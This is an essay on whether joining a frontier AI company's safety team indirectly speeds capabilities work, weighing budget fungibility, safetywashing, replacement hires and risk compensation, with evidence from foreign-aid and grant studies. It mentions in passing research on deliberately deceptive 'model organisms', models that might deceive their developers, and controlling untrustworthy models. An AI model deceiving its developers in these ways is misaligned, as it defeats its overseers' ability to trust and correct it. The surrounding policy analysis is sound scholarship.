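# Does hiring safety researchers help an AI company's capabilities work? Budgets, recruiting and investment

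## How a safety hire might help capabilities work

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, employ people to reduce the harm those models could do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety teams, and many people who worry about AI would like to join one. Some critics who share the worry advise against it, arguing that a safety researcher can help a company build more powerful models without ever working on those models. The hire may leave the company with more money for other things, or make it look careful enough to attract engineers and investors who would otherwise have stayed away. How large these side effects are compared with the good the researcher does is an open question.

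### Safety teams and the worry about speed

Safety work is research and engineering meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does, and other staff test models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in 2024), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also lists less obvious jobs, such as guarding models against theft and writing the rules a company follows before it releases a system.

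Some of the work is closer to enforcement. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Worried About AI Ending Humanity, Anthropic Is Hiring Someone to Help Dictate* that Anthropic's Safeguards team sets and enforces the limits on how people may use its model Claude. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company was looking for analysts to keep Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

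Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make models more powerful or more useful. Most jobs at a frontier company serve that purpose, and 80,000 Hours counts sales, fundraising and personnel among them. The prospect of a safety hire speeding up this work mainly worries people who expect very capable systems to be dangerous, perhaps to the point of human extinction, and who think nobody yet knows how to make them safe. In their view, faster progress leaves less time to learn how. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has some sympathy with this view. Dellinger reported that in September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging frontier companies, including Anthropic, to slow down.

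Others dispute that faster capabilities progress is harmful. Yann LeCun, whom 80,000 Hours described as Meta's chief AI scientist, is a prominent sceptic of AI safety concerns. Among people who do accept the danger, some doubt that delay helps. Computing power may keep growing while research is paused, so that progress jumps more suddenly when research resumes. An unusually responsible company that moves quickly might also keep less careful rivals from taking the lead. 80,000 Hours takes both points seriously, though it still regards "don't accelerate" as a sensible rule of thumb. A safety researcher's help with capabilities work is therefore a reason against joining only if faster progress at that company does harm. People who want the company to lead would see that help as a benefit.

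### Money, recruits and investors

A gift for one purpose can indirectly pay for another. Suppose a student spends $300 a month on groceries, and the student's parents start sending $200 a month on condition that it is spent on food. If the grocery bill rises only to $340, the student needs to contribute just $140 and has $160 more to spend on other things. The parents could check every receipt and find that the student had met their condition. Economists call this fungibility, the degree to which money or labour supplied for one purpose frees the recipient's own resources for another. Here it is 160/200, or 80%.

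Hiring a safety researcher can free up part of a company's safety budget, meaning the money, staff and computing power it devotes to safety work. Suppose managers want a piece of safety work done, and the next-best candidate would cost $1.2 million a year for work of equal quality. If a committed researcher does it for $900,000, the company has $300,000 to spend as it likes, on more safety work or on a larger model. The saving may come partly from a wage discount, the pay a worker gives up to work for an employer whose purpose or conduct they prefer, and partly from skill, if one strong researcher does the work of two.

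Whether the saving speeds up capabilities work depends on which resource limits that work. If a company cannot get enough chips or skilled engineers at any price, an extra $300,000 will not help it move much faster. A safety researcher can also slow capabilities work by persuading managers to run bigger safety experiments, which take computing power away from training.

The recruiting effect works through a company's safety reputation, which is outsiders' belief that it takes the risks of AI seriously, whether or not the belief is correct. A capabilities engineer with misgivings about AI might refuse an offer from a company without a respected safety team but accept the same offer from a company with one, or might ask for less pay there. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's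 culture clash*). But its founders were also safety-minded, and it now employs more than 5,000 people, so its early recruiting is weak evidence about what one more safety hire would do for it today.

The same reputation may also appeal to investors, who may expect a careful company to suffer fewer scandals, lawsuits and bans. Their money buys the computing power that larger models need. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, presents the company's legal form to prospective shareholders as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. Anthropic evidently does not think the commitment will deter them. It is harder to tell from the filing whether the commitment attracts them, since the company would have had to explain such an unusual structure anyway.

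A company can earn its safety reputation honestly and still attract capabilities researchers with it. Critics are often concerned about something worse, safetywashing, which means using safety work or safety language to make a company look more careful than it is. *Beware safety-washing* (2023) compares the practice with greenwashing, and one of its examples is a company that builds up a safety team, features it in the press and gives it little power. Among the harms it lists is that misled people go to work for harmful companies or support them financially, which are the recruiting and investment effects brought about by deception. One reader objected that outsiders can measure a firm's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the accusation may be used to attack anyone who favours a different approach.

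Safety researchers' work may also improve the models themselves. This is a more familiar way of helping capabilities work, and it is separate from the effects on money, recruiting and investment. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. The technique gave developers more control over their models, but it also made chatbots far more useful, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it has arguably sped up the whole field. Even if a researcher's findings turned out to be worthless and improved no model, the company would still have saved on the salary, and its safety team would still look reassuring from outside.

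Arguments about joining an AI company often blur the difference between safety roles and capabilities roles, and so do job offers. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. An applicant who agrees may end up working on capabilities directly, rather than helping indirectly through safety research.

### The quarrel over joining

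Remmelt Ellen (2024) states the recruiting effect most bluntly in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, arguing that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and market to consumers. In a letter to 80,000 Hours published with the argument, Ellen says companies will use alignment work to seem safety-conscious, and so fend off stricter rules and attract other talented, idealistic engineers. Ellen supports this by reasoning about incentives, without examples of engineers who joined for that reason. The recruiting effect is one of four grounds for Ellen's conclusion, so someone who thought it negligible could still agree that the research is net harmful. The other three are that safety methods cannot keep up with the growing complexity of AI systems, that safety findings spill over into products, and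 that competition changes what employers ask of their staff.

A reader asked Ellen whether it would be better if these companies had no safety staff at all. Ellen said it depends on the work, and would fully support employees who narrowed the uses a company builds its systems for. If a role is close to ceremonial, Ellen would prefer that the company not hire for it and admit openly that it is "recklessly scaling ahead". The reader wasn't convinced that the roles are ceremonial, and thought even a ceremonial one might be worth having, because capabilities researchers who eat lunch every day with someone worried about AI will probably take the worry more seriously.

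Joe Rogero goes further than Ellen in one respect, telling software engineers who ask about jobs at frontier companies not to take them. Rogero holds that most of the safety work there enables or excuses continued scaling (training ever larger models) while leaving the hard problems of alignment unsolved. Safety work enables scaling mainly through its results, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. It excuses scaling through its effect on a company's reputation, and only this part of Rogero's criticism bears on recruits and investors.

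Bilal Chughtai, writing shortly before starting on a frontier company's safety team, lists safetywashing as one of ten considerations against taking such a job, alongside bureaucracy and limits on speaking in public. Chughtai thinks its importance depends on the role and on how much one trusts the company's leaders. One reader thought safetywashing was among the most important reasons against joining and that Chughtai had given it too little space. Another replied that companies can buy goodwill more cheaply with other kinds of safety work.

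80,000 Hours says the answer depends on the role. It advises most people against taking jobs that mainly speed a company up, but it thinks some safety jobs are among the best available for reducing the risk. It guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers risk on net even when it also accelerates the field, though it concedes that experts disagree sharply about which research does so. This guess is about research that makes models more useful, so it does not answer Ellen's point about reputation. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

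People who take these jobs sometimes agree with part of the critics' case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, acknowledged that a move like this can make someone seem to endorse a company more than they do, and so promote misplaced trust in it. Carlsmith published a long account of the decision partly to limit this effect, setting out disagreements with the company as well as reasons for joining. It is unclear how many of the people who notice such a move will read the explanation.

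By late 2026 the accusation had spread well beyond online forums. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, charges that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release from one of the signatories, dates the statement to 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Both sides suppose that a safety reputation brings a company business, but they disagree about whether Anthropic deserves its reputation and whether that business does good.

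### What happens if the candidate declines

Carlsmith separates a company's overall effect on the world from the marginal effect of one more hire, a distinction the debate tends to blur. Carlsmith thinks, with some doubt, that Anthropic is probably good for the world, but does not regard that as decisive, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation and presumably harm inside a good one. The decision depends on the marginal effect, which is the difference between the world in which the candidate accepts and the world in which the candidate declines.

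If a company does not hire a particular safety researcher, it usually hires someone else, the replacement hire, and its team and reputation stay nearly the same. The average effect of safety researchers on recruiting is therefore a misleading guide to the effect of one more hire. If a company's 100 safety researchers have together attracted 50 capabilities researchers who would not otherwise have come, the average is half a recruit each. But hardly any applicant will know or care whether the team has 100 members or 101, so the next hire may attract nobody. A famous hire can have a larger effect, because applicants may have heard of that person and of nobody else on the team.

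The same comparison shrinks the good side of the ledger. A researcher's direct value is the reduction in risk that their own work produces, compared with what the replacement hire would have produced. The offset is the share of that value which indirect help to capabilities work cancels:

offset = added risk from indirect help ÷ direct value

Suppose a researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten units more than a replacement would have, but also brings the company more money, recruits and investment than the replacement would have, which raises the risk by two units. That increase offsets 20% of the benefit. If the offset were above 100%, the researcher would do more good by not taking the job. If the replacement would have saved the company as much money and reassured as many people, the offset would be zero, no matter how much the whole safety team had improved the company's image.

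One person who replied to Ellen argued roughly that if you turn the job down, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it, and the safetywashing will go ahead almost as well without you. 80,000 Hours gives this argument little weight because it thinks replacement is too hard to model. Ellen responded that the choice shouldn't be judged one person at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs, Ellen argued, a whole community would notice that something was wrong and might begin to restrict the companies' work. That could be true, since many refusals together might empty a safety team and ruin a reputation that one refusal wouldn't affect. But this is an argument for a boycott, and a candidate deciding on a single offer can't assume that others will refuse too.

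The evidence for estimating the formula's terms is scattered. Economists have modelled how organisations divide a budget, and have measured fungibility in foreign aid and public spending. Spending figures and headcounts exist for AI companies, but they are often rough. For example, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Records of staff moves show who went where, but seldom why. Surveys and field experiments, mostly in other industries, test whether an employer's purpose attracts applicants, and examples from individual companies give some idea of what investors and customers reward. Each of these sources covers only one step, and no study has measured the whole effect of one additional safety hire on the pace of a company's capabilities work.

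## Models of how a company divides money between safety and capabilities

The student was given the grocery money, but an AI company has to pay the researchers it hires. A hire can therefore free up only the difference between what the work is worth to the company and what the researcher costs. If a researcher does work worth $1.3 million to the company, hiring them for $1.0 million leaves $0.3 million to spend elsewhere, while hiring them for $1.3 million leaves nothing.

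Cost here includes the chips and managers' time a researcher uses, as well as pay. The value of the work to the company is what it would otherwise have spent to get it, which may have little to do with the work's value to the world. For example, a discovery that prevents a catastrophe frees no money if the company never planned to pay for that research.

### Equal returns on the last dollar

The simplest model treats the company as a business that wants the highest return from a fixed budget, B, which it divides between safety, S, and capabilities, C:

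B = S + C

Capabilities work earns money because better models sell. Safety work earns money too, up to a point, by protecting the brand and preventing failures that would bring lawsuits or new regulation. Both returns fall as spending rises, because managers do the most profitable things first. If the last dollar of safety work earned $1.50 and the last dollar of capabilities work earned $1.20, managers would gain 30 cents by moving a dollar from capabilities to safety. They stop moving money when the two are equal:

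return on the last dollar of S = return on the last dollar of C

Another candidate's job would be to train chatbots to refuse requests for help with crimes. Managers have already worked out how much of this training is profitable. If the candidate declines, the company has less of it than it wants, so the next dollar spent on it would earn more than a dollar spent on capabilities, and managers hire someone else. Safety work that the company wants for commercial reasons would therefore happen anyway, and the candidate would add almost no direct value, apart from any difference in quality between their work and the replacement's.

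That difference could still matter a good deal. A company that only wants its models to pass certain tests may accept a fix that hides a problem, while a researcher who worries about catastrophe is more likely to notice the problem and object.

A recruit who costs less than their work is worth has the same effect as a slightly larger budget. The company can buy everything it bought before and have $0.3 million left. How it divides that sum depends on how quickly the returns to safety and capabilities work fall as it does more of each. If doubling either kind of work halves the return on its last dollar, and the company starts with nine times as much capabilities work as safety work, it will keep that ratio, putting $0.27 million into capabilities and $0.03 million into safety.

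The model weakens the case for joining mainly by reducing the direct value. If that value is nearly zero, even a trivial amount of freed money can offset more than 100% of it, but the harm is still tiny. A candidate would then lose little by either taking or refusing the job.

The argument is limited because safety budgets are small compared with the rest of a frontier company's spending, so there isn't much money in them to free. It also applies less to safety work that has no commercial purpose. Research on whether a future model might deceive its developers may do nothing for this year's product, and a company that looked only at returns would not replace the person who does it. Some managers may also care about catastrophic risk for its own sake and spend more on safety than is profitable.

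*Safety and performance with competing managers* models safety as a public good. Every developer can cause a disaster that hurts all the others, so each benefits from safety that its rivals pay for. Each then buys less safety than would be best even for the developers as a group. A researcher who gets a company to do more safety work than it finds profitable therefore helps make up this shortfall, while one who does the profitable work is mostly doing a job the company would have hired someone else to do.

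The profitable amount of safety spending also changes over time. A public failure raises the return on safety work. The 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI accidentally caused while testing its models' hacking skills, plausibly had this effect. So a researcher who prevents small, visible failures may reduce the pressure on managers to spend more on safety.

### Four ways the budget could respond

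Managers may follow simpler rules instead of adjusting every dollar for profit. Depending on the rule, hiring the same safety researcher can raise capabilities spending, lower it or leave it unchanged. In an invented example, a company has $1 billion a year and, without the recruit, spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on capabilities. The recruit costs $1 million and does work that would otherwise cost $1.3 million.

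| What the company does | Safety spending ($m) | Safety work at its usual price ($m) | Capabilities spending ($m) | Unspent ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not get the recruit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 900.0 | 0 |
| Keeps a fixed safety budget | 100.0 | 100.3 | 900.0 | 0 |
| Keeps a fixed target for safety output | 99.7 | 100.0 | 900.3 | 0 |
| Adds an extra post from a fixed total | 101.0 | 101.3 | 899.0 | 0 |
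| Keeps the target, but cash is not the binding constraint | 99.7 | 100.0 | 900.0 | 0.3 |

With a fixed safety budget, the head of safety spends the saving on more safety work, and none of it reaches the capabilities teams. This would happen at a company that gives its safety team a yearly sum and lets the team decide how to use it, at least until managers set the next year's sum. If managers notice that the team achieved more than they expected and reduce its budget, the saving leaves the safety budget a year later.

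Critics of joining have in mind a company with a fixed target for safety output. The company wants a certain list of tests and safeguards, gets them for $0.3 million less, and moves the whole saving to capabilities. A company would come close to this if it had promised regulators or customers particular tests before each release and wanted no safety work beyond them. Even in this case, capabilities spending rises by only a thirtieth of one percent.

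The extra post takes money from capabilities if the company's total budget is fixed. In this case, the company creates a job it would not otherwise have opened, perhaps because an unusually good candidate turned up. Nobody else would have done the work, so there is no saving to offset the $1.0 million cost. For the same reason, the recruit's direct value is highest in this case.

If cash isn't what limits how many chips and engineers the company can get, the $0.3 million stays in the bank. It may still matter later if cash runs short, or if it lets the company raise a little less from investors.

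Labour can move between safety and capabilities even when money can't. Suppose the company would have moved one of its own engineers from capabilities to safety if it hadn't found a safety researcher to hire. Hiring the researcher keeps that engineer on capabilities, which could speed up that work more than an extra $0.3 million would, since the company can't hire additional skilled engineers.

A discount from one recruit also has a different effect from a discount across the whole profession. If every safety researcher did $1.3 million worth of work for $1.0 million, a company with a fixed output target could get its $100 million worth of safety work for about $77 million. The $23 million left over would raise capabilities spending by about 2.6%, which is no longer negligible. But a company that equalised returns would buy more safety work, because each further piece would be cheaper. On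 the earlier assumption that doubling the work halves the return, it would still spend exactly $100 million on safety, get work that used to cost $130 million, and free no money for capabilities. One recruit's discount doesn't lead the company to buy more safety work, because the next piece costs as much as before.

### Whether the company would find someone else

The table's fixed-target row assumes that the company could have bought the same work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to doubt this in a reply to people who excuse harmful jobs by saying that someone else would do them, and the reasons apply equally to useful jobs. A company that offers someone a job has some reason to think they will do it better than the runner-up. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that frontier companies are short of talent, so one more able person probably increases the total work done. 80,000 Hours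 also says safety roles are very hard to fill because they can require years of experience and a close understanding of both the technology and its risks.

A shortage of talent can increase the money a recruit frees or eliminate it. It raises the price of a replacement, so if the only comparable researcher would cost $2 million, a recruit hired for $1 million might save the company $1 million instead of $0.3 million. But if the company would have left the post vacant rather than pay $2 million, the recruit saves it nothing and costs it $1 million.

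The invented figures give a rough break-even point. Let q be the chance that the company would have filled the post at $1.3 million, and suppose that any money it does not spend on safety goes to capabilities. The expected change in capabilities spending, in millions of dollars, is then:

0.3q − 1.0(1 − q) = 1.3q − 1.0

This is positive only if q is above about 77%. At 90% the recruit adds $0.17 million to capabilities spending, and at 50% the recruit reduces it by $0.35 million. A candidate who thinks there is a fair chance the job would otherwise stay open should therefore expect to reduce capabilities spending, unless the company would have kept the unspent money in its safety budget. A bigger gap between worth and cost lowers the break-even point, so the worry about freed money is most serious for people whose work is worth much more than their pay and whose work the company would certainly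 buy from someone else if they didn't take the job.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) bears on which safety research a company is sure to fund. It sorts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considers what a company stood to gain from each type of research in reputation, in meeting regulations, and in more useful products.

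Research on training with human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers. It benefits companies in all three ways, by making chatbots more useful, less insulting and less likely to give illegal advice. Interpretability made up another 24%, though its commercial returns are less direct. Robustness, or getting models to behave acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs, made up 13%, and tests for dangerous properties 11%. Delaney and colleagues mostly saw no reason for companies to lose interest in these areas. Someone who takes an ordinary job in one of them is probably doing work the company would have paid for anyway.

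The researchers identified three areas that companies seemed likely to neglect. One was the study of "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately build with a fault, such as deceptiveness, so they can test remedies. This work does little for products, may alarm the public, and could help show in court that a company knew of a danger. Another was the safety of many AI systems interacting, where it is hard to tell whose system caused a failure and so whom to blame. The third was "safety by design", the search for safer alternatives to current methods of building AI, which may take many years to produce benefits. Together, these areas accounted for three of the 80 papers.

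A recruit in a neglected research area may still be replaceable. If a company advertises a job studying model organisms, it must want that work done, and would hire the runner-up for the same reason. Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would affect the choice of research, but they noted that Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms and might continue that work whatever the incentives. A recruit is more likely to be irreplaceable if they can choose their own topic after joining and would choose one that the runner-up wouldn't.

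Paper counts are also an imperfect guide to spending. Companies may keep robustness research private because publishing it would help attackers. The counts stop in mid-2024, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more in some areas where they had done little, such as methods for preventing a misaligned model from doing harm.

Their analysis is more useful for showing that a company may want some safety work done badly. A company has good reason to test its models for dangerous abilities, since regulators increasingly ask for the results, but it also has reason to design tests that its models will pass. A replacement hire who wrote easy tests would satisfy the company as well as one who wrote hard ones. The company would therefore do the same amount of testing whether or not a committed researcher joined, but the value of that testing to the public could differ greatly.

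Delaney and colleagues also suppose that a good safety reputation helps a company attract talent and customers, and that impressive interpretability work helps with hiring. They present this as a likely incentive and do not test it on hiring records. If they are right, easier recruiting is part of the commercial return on safety spending, and managers already take it into account. Managers would then fill a vacant safety research job partly for the recruiting benefit, so the company would get most of that benefit whoever took the job.

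### When a company has a safety budget at all

People who talk about money moving between safety and capabilities assume that managers weigh one against the other. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when managers do this. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit harm from untrustworthy AI models, uses "safety budget" to mean a developer's willingness to give up usefulness for safety. This may involve spending money, accepting a delay or deciding not to release a model. One safety measure might set a developer back as much as slowing all of its staff and computers by 20%.

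A safety-minded person can help such a developer reduce risk more for each bit of usefulness it gives up, or persuade it to give up more usefulness. Most technical researchers are hired to do the first, so the question about freed money is about how their work changes the amount of usefulness the developer is willing to give up.

Redwood Research thinks the budget idea works well for a developer that shares the safety-minded person's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. This developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. The idea also works when a developer lets safety-minded people choose the measures, up to a limit on the total loss of usefulness. If one measure starts to reduce usefulness less, they can use the difference for another measure. This is close to the fixed safety budget in the table, but measured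 in usefulness instead of dollars.

The idea fails when a company acts on safety to satisfy outsiders whose beliefs differ from the researcher's. Governments may require a specific safeguard, or an outside assessor may concentrate on risks that are easy to explain to an audience. The company then chooses measures that will satisfy them, perhaps with little regard for how much risk those measures remove. Redwood Research suspects that these cases may matter more than the simple ones. A recruit who makes a compulsory test cheaper helps the company meet a fixed target, and there is no general safety budget for the saving to go into.

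Redwood Research also gives a reason why freed money may do less harm than critics fear. If each gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a developer that becomes stronger in any way will give up more for safety. The company in the nine-to-one split did this when it put a tenth of its windfall into safety. Redwood Research applies the argument to developers that are reasonable but rushed, and warns that the effect is weaker in practice. Advances spread to rivals through products, staff moves, gossip and hacking, so the company soon loses the lead that would have let it be careful.

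*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reaches a related result with a formal model of competing developers. Safety tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when rivals are evenly matched, because competition pushes them to spend on performance. A saving of $0.3 million is too small to give any developer such an advantage, so the extra safety spending from a single hire would offset at most a small part of an already small harm. The effect would matter more to someone deciding whether to help a company on a large scale, but even then, whether it improved safety would depend on how close the rivals are.

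### Taking more risk because safety has improved

In the cases discussed so far, a safety recruit helps capabilities work by saving the company money. A recruit who costs as much as their work is worth can still help capabilities work if managers respond to better safety by building or releasing more dangerous systems. Economists call this risk compensation. The classic example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other kinds of safety measure found little or no such effect, though there is strong evidence of it in NASCAR racing.

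Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works out when the effect would cancel all the benefit of safety work. The model has one developer, and its letters stand for amounts of work and capability, not dollars. Given an amount of safety work S, the developer chooses how capable a system to release, C. The system either causes a catastrophe at once or is safe:

chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

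developer's expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The catastrophe has a payoff of zero, and k is the payoff from releasing no AI at all. If k is positive, the developer would rather live without AI than suffer the catastrophe. For each unit of C, a small increase raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer raises C until the two proportions are equal, at C = S − k, or releases nothing if S is smaller than k.

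The offset is exactly 100% when k is zero. The developer then sets C equal to S, so the chance of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. When k is positive, which Trammell thinks more typical, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. If k and S are both 1, the developer releases nothing and survival is certain. If S rises to 2, the developer chooses a C of 1 and the chance of survival falls to 61%. If S rises to 4, C rises to 3 and the chance falls to 47%.

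This result depends on the assumption that greater capability always brings further benefits. If raising C above 3 brings no benefit, then raising S from 4 to 8 leaves C unchanged and increases the chance of survival from 47% to 69%. Trammell draws an analogy with aeroplanes. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so early safety improvements probably led to more crashes by making flight popular. Once people were flying about as much as they wanted, further improvements saved lives.

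The offset is therefore full or worse only if the developer considers a catastrophe no better than life without AI, and fear of catastrophe keeps its capabilities well below the level it would otherwise choose. The formula also assumes that safety work makes a given increase in capability less dangerous, in proportion to the amount of work. Trammell did not claim to know whether the effect is large for AI. In 2024 Trammell thought that safety concerns were not holding companies back much, which would make the effect weak, but expected this could change once systems offered enormous benefits along with serious danger.

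Risk compensation is easily confused with fungibility because both begin with a company reacting to safety work. Trammell uses "crowding out" for a company that does less safety work of its own because others have done some, as in the fixed output target. In risk compensation, the company may do as much safety work as before, but it raises C because it thinks the danger has fallen. Useless research can free money if the company would have paid more for it elsewhere, but it leads to extra risk-taking only if managers mistake it for progress. Excellent research bought at full price could lead to a great deal of risk-taking even though it frees no money.

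The two effects also grow differently. The money a recruit frees can't exceed the difference between what their work is worth to the company and what it costs, and for most people that difference is tiny relative to a frontier company's finances. Risk compensation grows with how much safer the work makes the company's systems, so a brilliant researcher's larger direct value doesn't reduce the share that is offset. In Trammell's model with k at zero, the offset is 100% however much the researcher achieves.

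The kind of safety work a recruit does then matters more than the salary. Making models safer may encourage managers to push capabilities further, while finding that a model is more dangerous than managers believed gives them a reason to hold back. Trammell suggests testing models for such dangers as a way around this problem.

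## Measured fungibility in aid, public budgets and firms

The invented company either kept the whole $0.3 million saving in its safety budget or moved it all to capabilities, depending on its budget rule. Nobody has measured where a real AI company falls between those extremes. Economists have measured fungibility for governments that receive foreign aid, states and towns that receive grants, and other firms, all of which have accounts that are easier to get.

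### Foreign aid

A government that receives a loan for schools can use it to replace its own school spending, then spend the money it saves on something else. Inspecting the schools won't reveal this, so economists look at the whole budget.

They estimate how much a sector's spending rises when the government has an extra dollar of its own, and how much it rises when a donor provides a dollar earmarked for that sector. If the two increases are equal, the government is treating the earmarked dollar like any other, and the aid is fully fungible. If the earmarked dollar raises the sector's spending by a full dollar, the aid is not fungible at all. For cases in between:

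fungibility = (1 − rise per earmarked dollar) ÷ (1 − rise per ordinary dollar)

*A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) applied this test to low-interest loans that 14 developing countries received between 1971 and 1990. It controlled for differences in income, schooling, infant mortality, farming's share of the economy and neighbours' military spending.

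| Sector | Rise per ordinary dollar | Rise per earmarked dollar | Fungibility | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | $0.10 | $0.92 | 9% | 24 points |
| Energy | $0.01 | $0.36 | 65% | 9 points |
| Agriculture | $0.03 | −$0.05 | 108% | 16 points |
| Education | $0.08 | $1.55 | −60% | 158 points |
| Health | $0.02 | −$0.31 | 133% | 118 points |

Governments spent transport loans almost entirely on transport, while farm loans added nothing to farm spending. The figures for education and health are too imprecise to be useful. Feyzioglu and colleagues found no sign that aid funded military spending. They were unsure why transport was different, but suggested that lenders often required governments to pay part of each project's cost. Transport projects are also large and hard to divide, which leaves a government less spending of its own to cut.

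Even the more precise figures depend on the method. When the three economists estimated fungibility for all the sectors together, they got 190% for agriculture with one set of spending data and 99% with another. The estimate for transport was close to zero with both.

A government can also use aid to cut taxes instead of increasing spending. A dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents in the 14 countries, but by only 33 cents in a larger sample of 38. A company does something similar when it holds a saving as cash or raises less money from investors.

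Studies of single countries disagree just as sharply. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Pack and Pack, 1990) found that Indonesia spent aid largely as donors intended. *Foreign Aid and the Question of Fungibility* (Pack and Pack, 1993) found that the Dominican Republic had thwarted its donors' intentions. A review, *Fiscal Effects of Aid* (McGillivray and Morrissey, 2001), lists the estimates of fungibility as zero for Indonesia and 79% for the Dominican Republic.

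Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between governments. The 14-country sample included Bangladesh, Mexico and Zaire. McGillivray and Morrissey regard such variety as a weakness, since an average across these countries may describe none of them. They add that no study had very precise figures for how much aid donors had meant for each purpose.

Donors spend some aid themselves, so it never enters the recipient government's budget. Economists who look for it there may wrongly conclude that the government diverted it. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, accounted for this in education and health and got lower estimates of fungibility than many earlier studies. Technical cooperation, meaning donor-supplied expertise and training, displaced at most a little of the governments' own spending.

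Technical cooperation is the closest of these examples to a safety hire, because it provides skilled work instead of cash. But donors pay for the experts they send, while a company pays its own researchers, so only what the company saves on a researcher resembles aid. If fungibility were 65%, as for energy loans, $195,000 of a $300,000 saving would go into the company's general funds, and safety would get its usual share of that. If fungibility were 9%, $27,000 would go into general funds.

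Donors could try to prevent diversion by requiring governments to add the aid to their previous spending. Feyzioglu and colleagues explain that this is hard to enforce because governments' own revenues vary from year to year, so past spending is a poor guide to what a government would have spent without the aid. An AI company's budget can change even faster. Its safety budget could grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been if safety researchers had cost more.

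### Grants that stay where they land

In 1835 the United States government had paid off its debt and had money left over, so Congress decided to share the surplus among the states. Hines and Thaler recount in *The Flypaper Effect* (1995) that politicians expected the states to spend the money on public works.

Simple economic theory predicts that states would spend little of such a grant and return most of it through lower taxes. A grant makes a state's residents richer, as a pay rise would, and most states spend only 5 to 10 cents of each extra dollar their residents earn. Hines and Thaler found that many studies contradicted this prediction, and that some estimated spending rose by nearly a dollar for each dollar granted. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money seems to stick where it hits.

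Inman (2008), in a later review also called *The Flypaper Effect*, gives typical estimates that public spending rises by 2 to 5 cents for each extra dollar of residents' income and by 30 cents to a dollar for each dollar of grants. With these estimates, the aid formula gives a fungibility between zero and about 74%.

These estimates could overstate how much road grants increase road spending if the states that most want roads also bargain hardest for the grants, since those states would spend more on roads anyway. Similarly, an AI company that cares about safety may both attract committed researchers and spend generously on safety, without the first causing the second.

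The most useful studies in Inman's review deal with this by looking at money that governments received for unrelated reasons. Sweden gave extra aid to municipalities that had lost more than 2% of their residents to migration over ten years. Municipalities just over that threshold spent all of the extra aid and returned none of it to taxpayers. American states spent about 40 cents of each dollar of an unexpected tax windfall after a 1986 reform. American school districts spent all of an increase in federal aid in the first year, but within three years most of it had gone back to residents as lower local taxes.

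Inman thinks the best explanation for the flypaper effect is that voters can't fully control what officials do with public money. This fits a study of New York school districts, which found the effect in districts with more than 20,000 students but not in smaller ones. *The Flypaper Sticks Even When Aid Travels Overseas* (Marshall, Saunoris and Woodbury, 2021) found a partial flypaper effect in foreign aid, with each dollar of aid raising public spending by 21 to 42 cents.

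The head of a large safety team may be able to keep savings in much the same way if executives don't follow the details. But executives have more power over a team's budget than voters have over a state's, and they may use it in less than the three years seen in the school districts.

Hiring someone at a low salary also doesn't give the company money earmarked for safety. If the company gives its safety team a fixed number of posts, the team can't use one person's low salary to hire another, and the company keeps the saving.

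### Money moving between divisions

Hines and Thaler cite studies of firms in which money also seemed to stay where it first arrived. If it always did, a saving in one division would never pay for work in another. The 1986 fall in oil prices let economists test whether divisions share money. Many large oil companies also owned businesses in other industries, and if each business invested according to its own prospects, trouble in the oil division shouldn't have affected investment in the others.

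Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, found that the non-oil businesses cut investment significantly compared with the median for their industries. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. Lamont concluded that the divisions of a company depend on a common pool of money.

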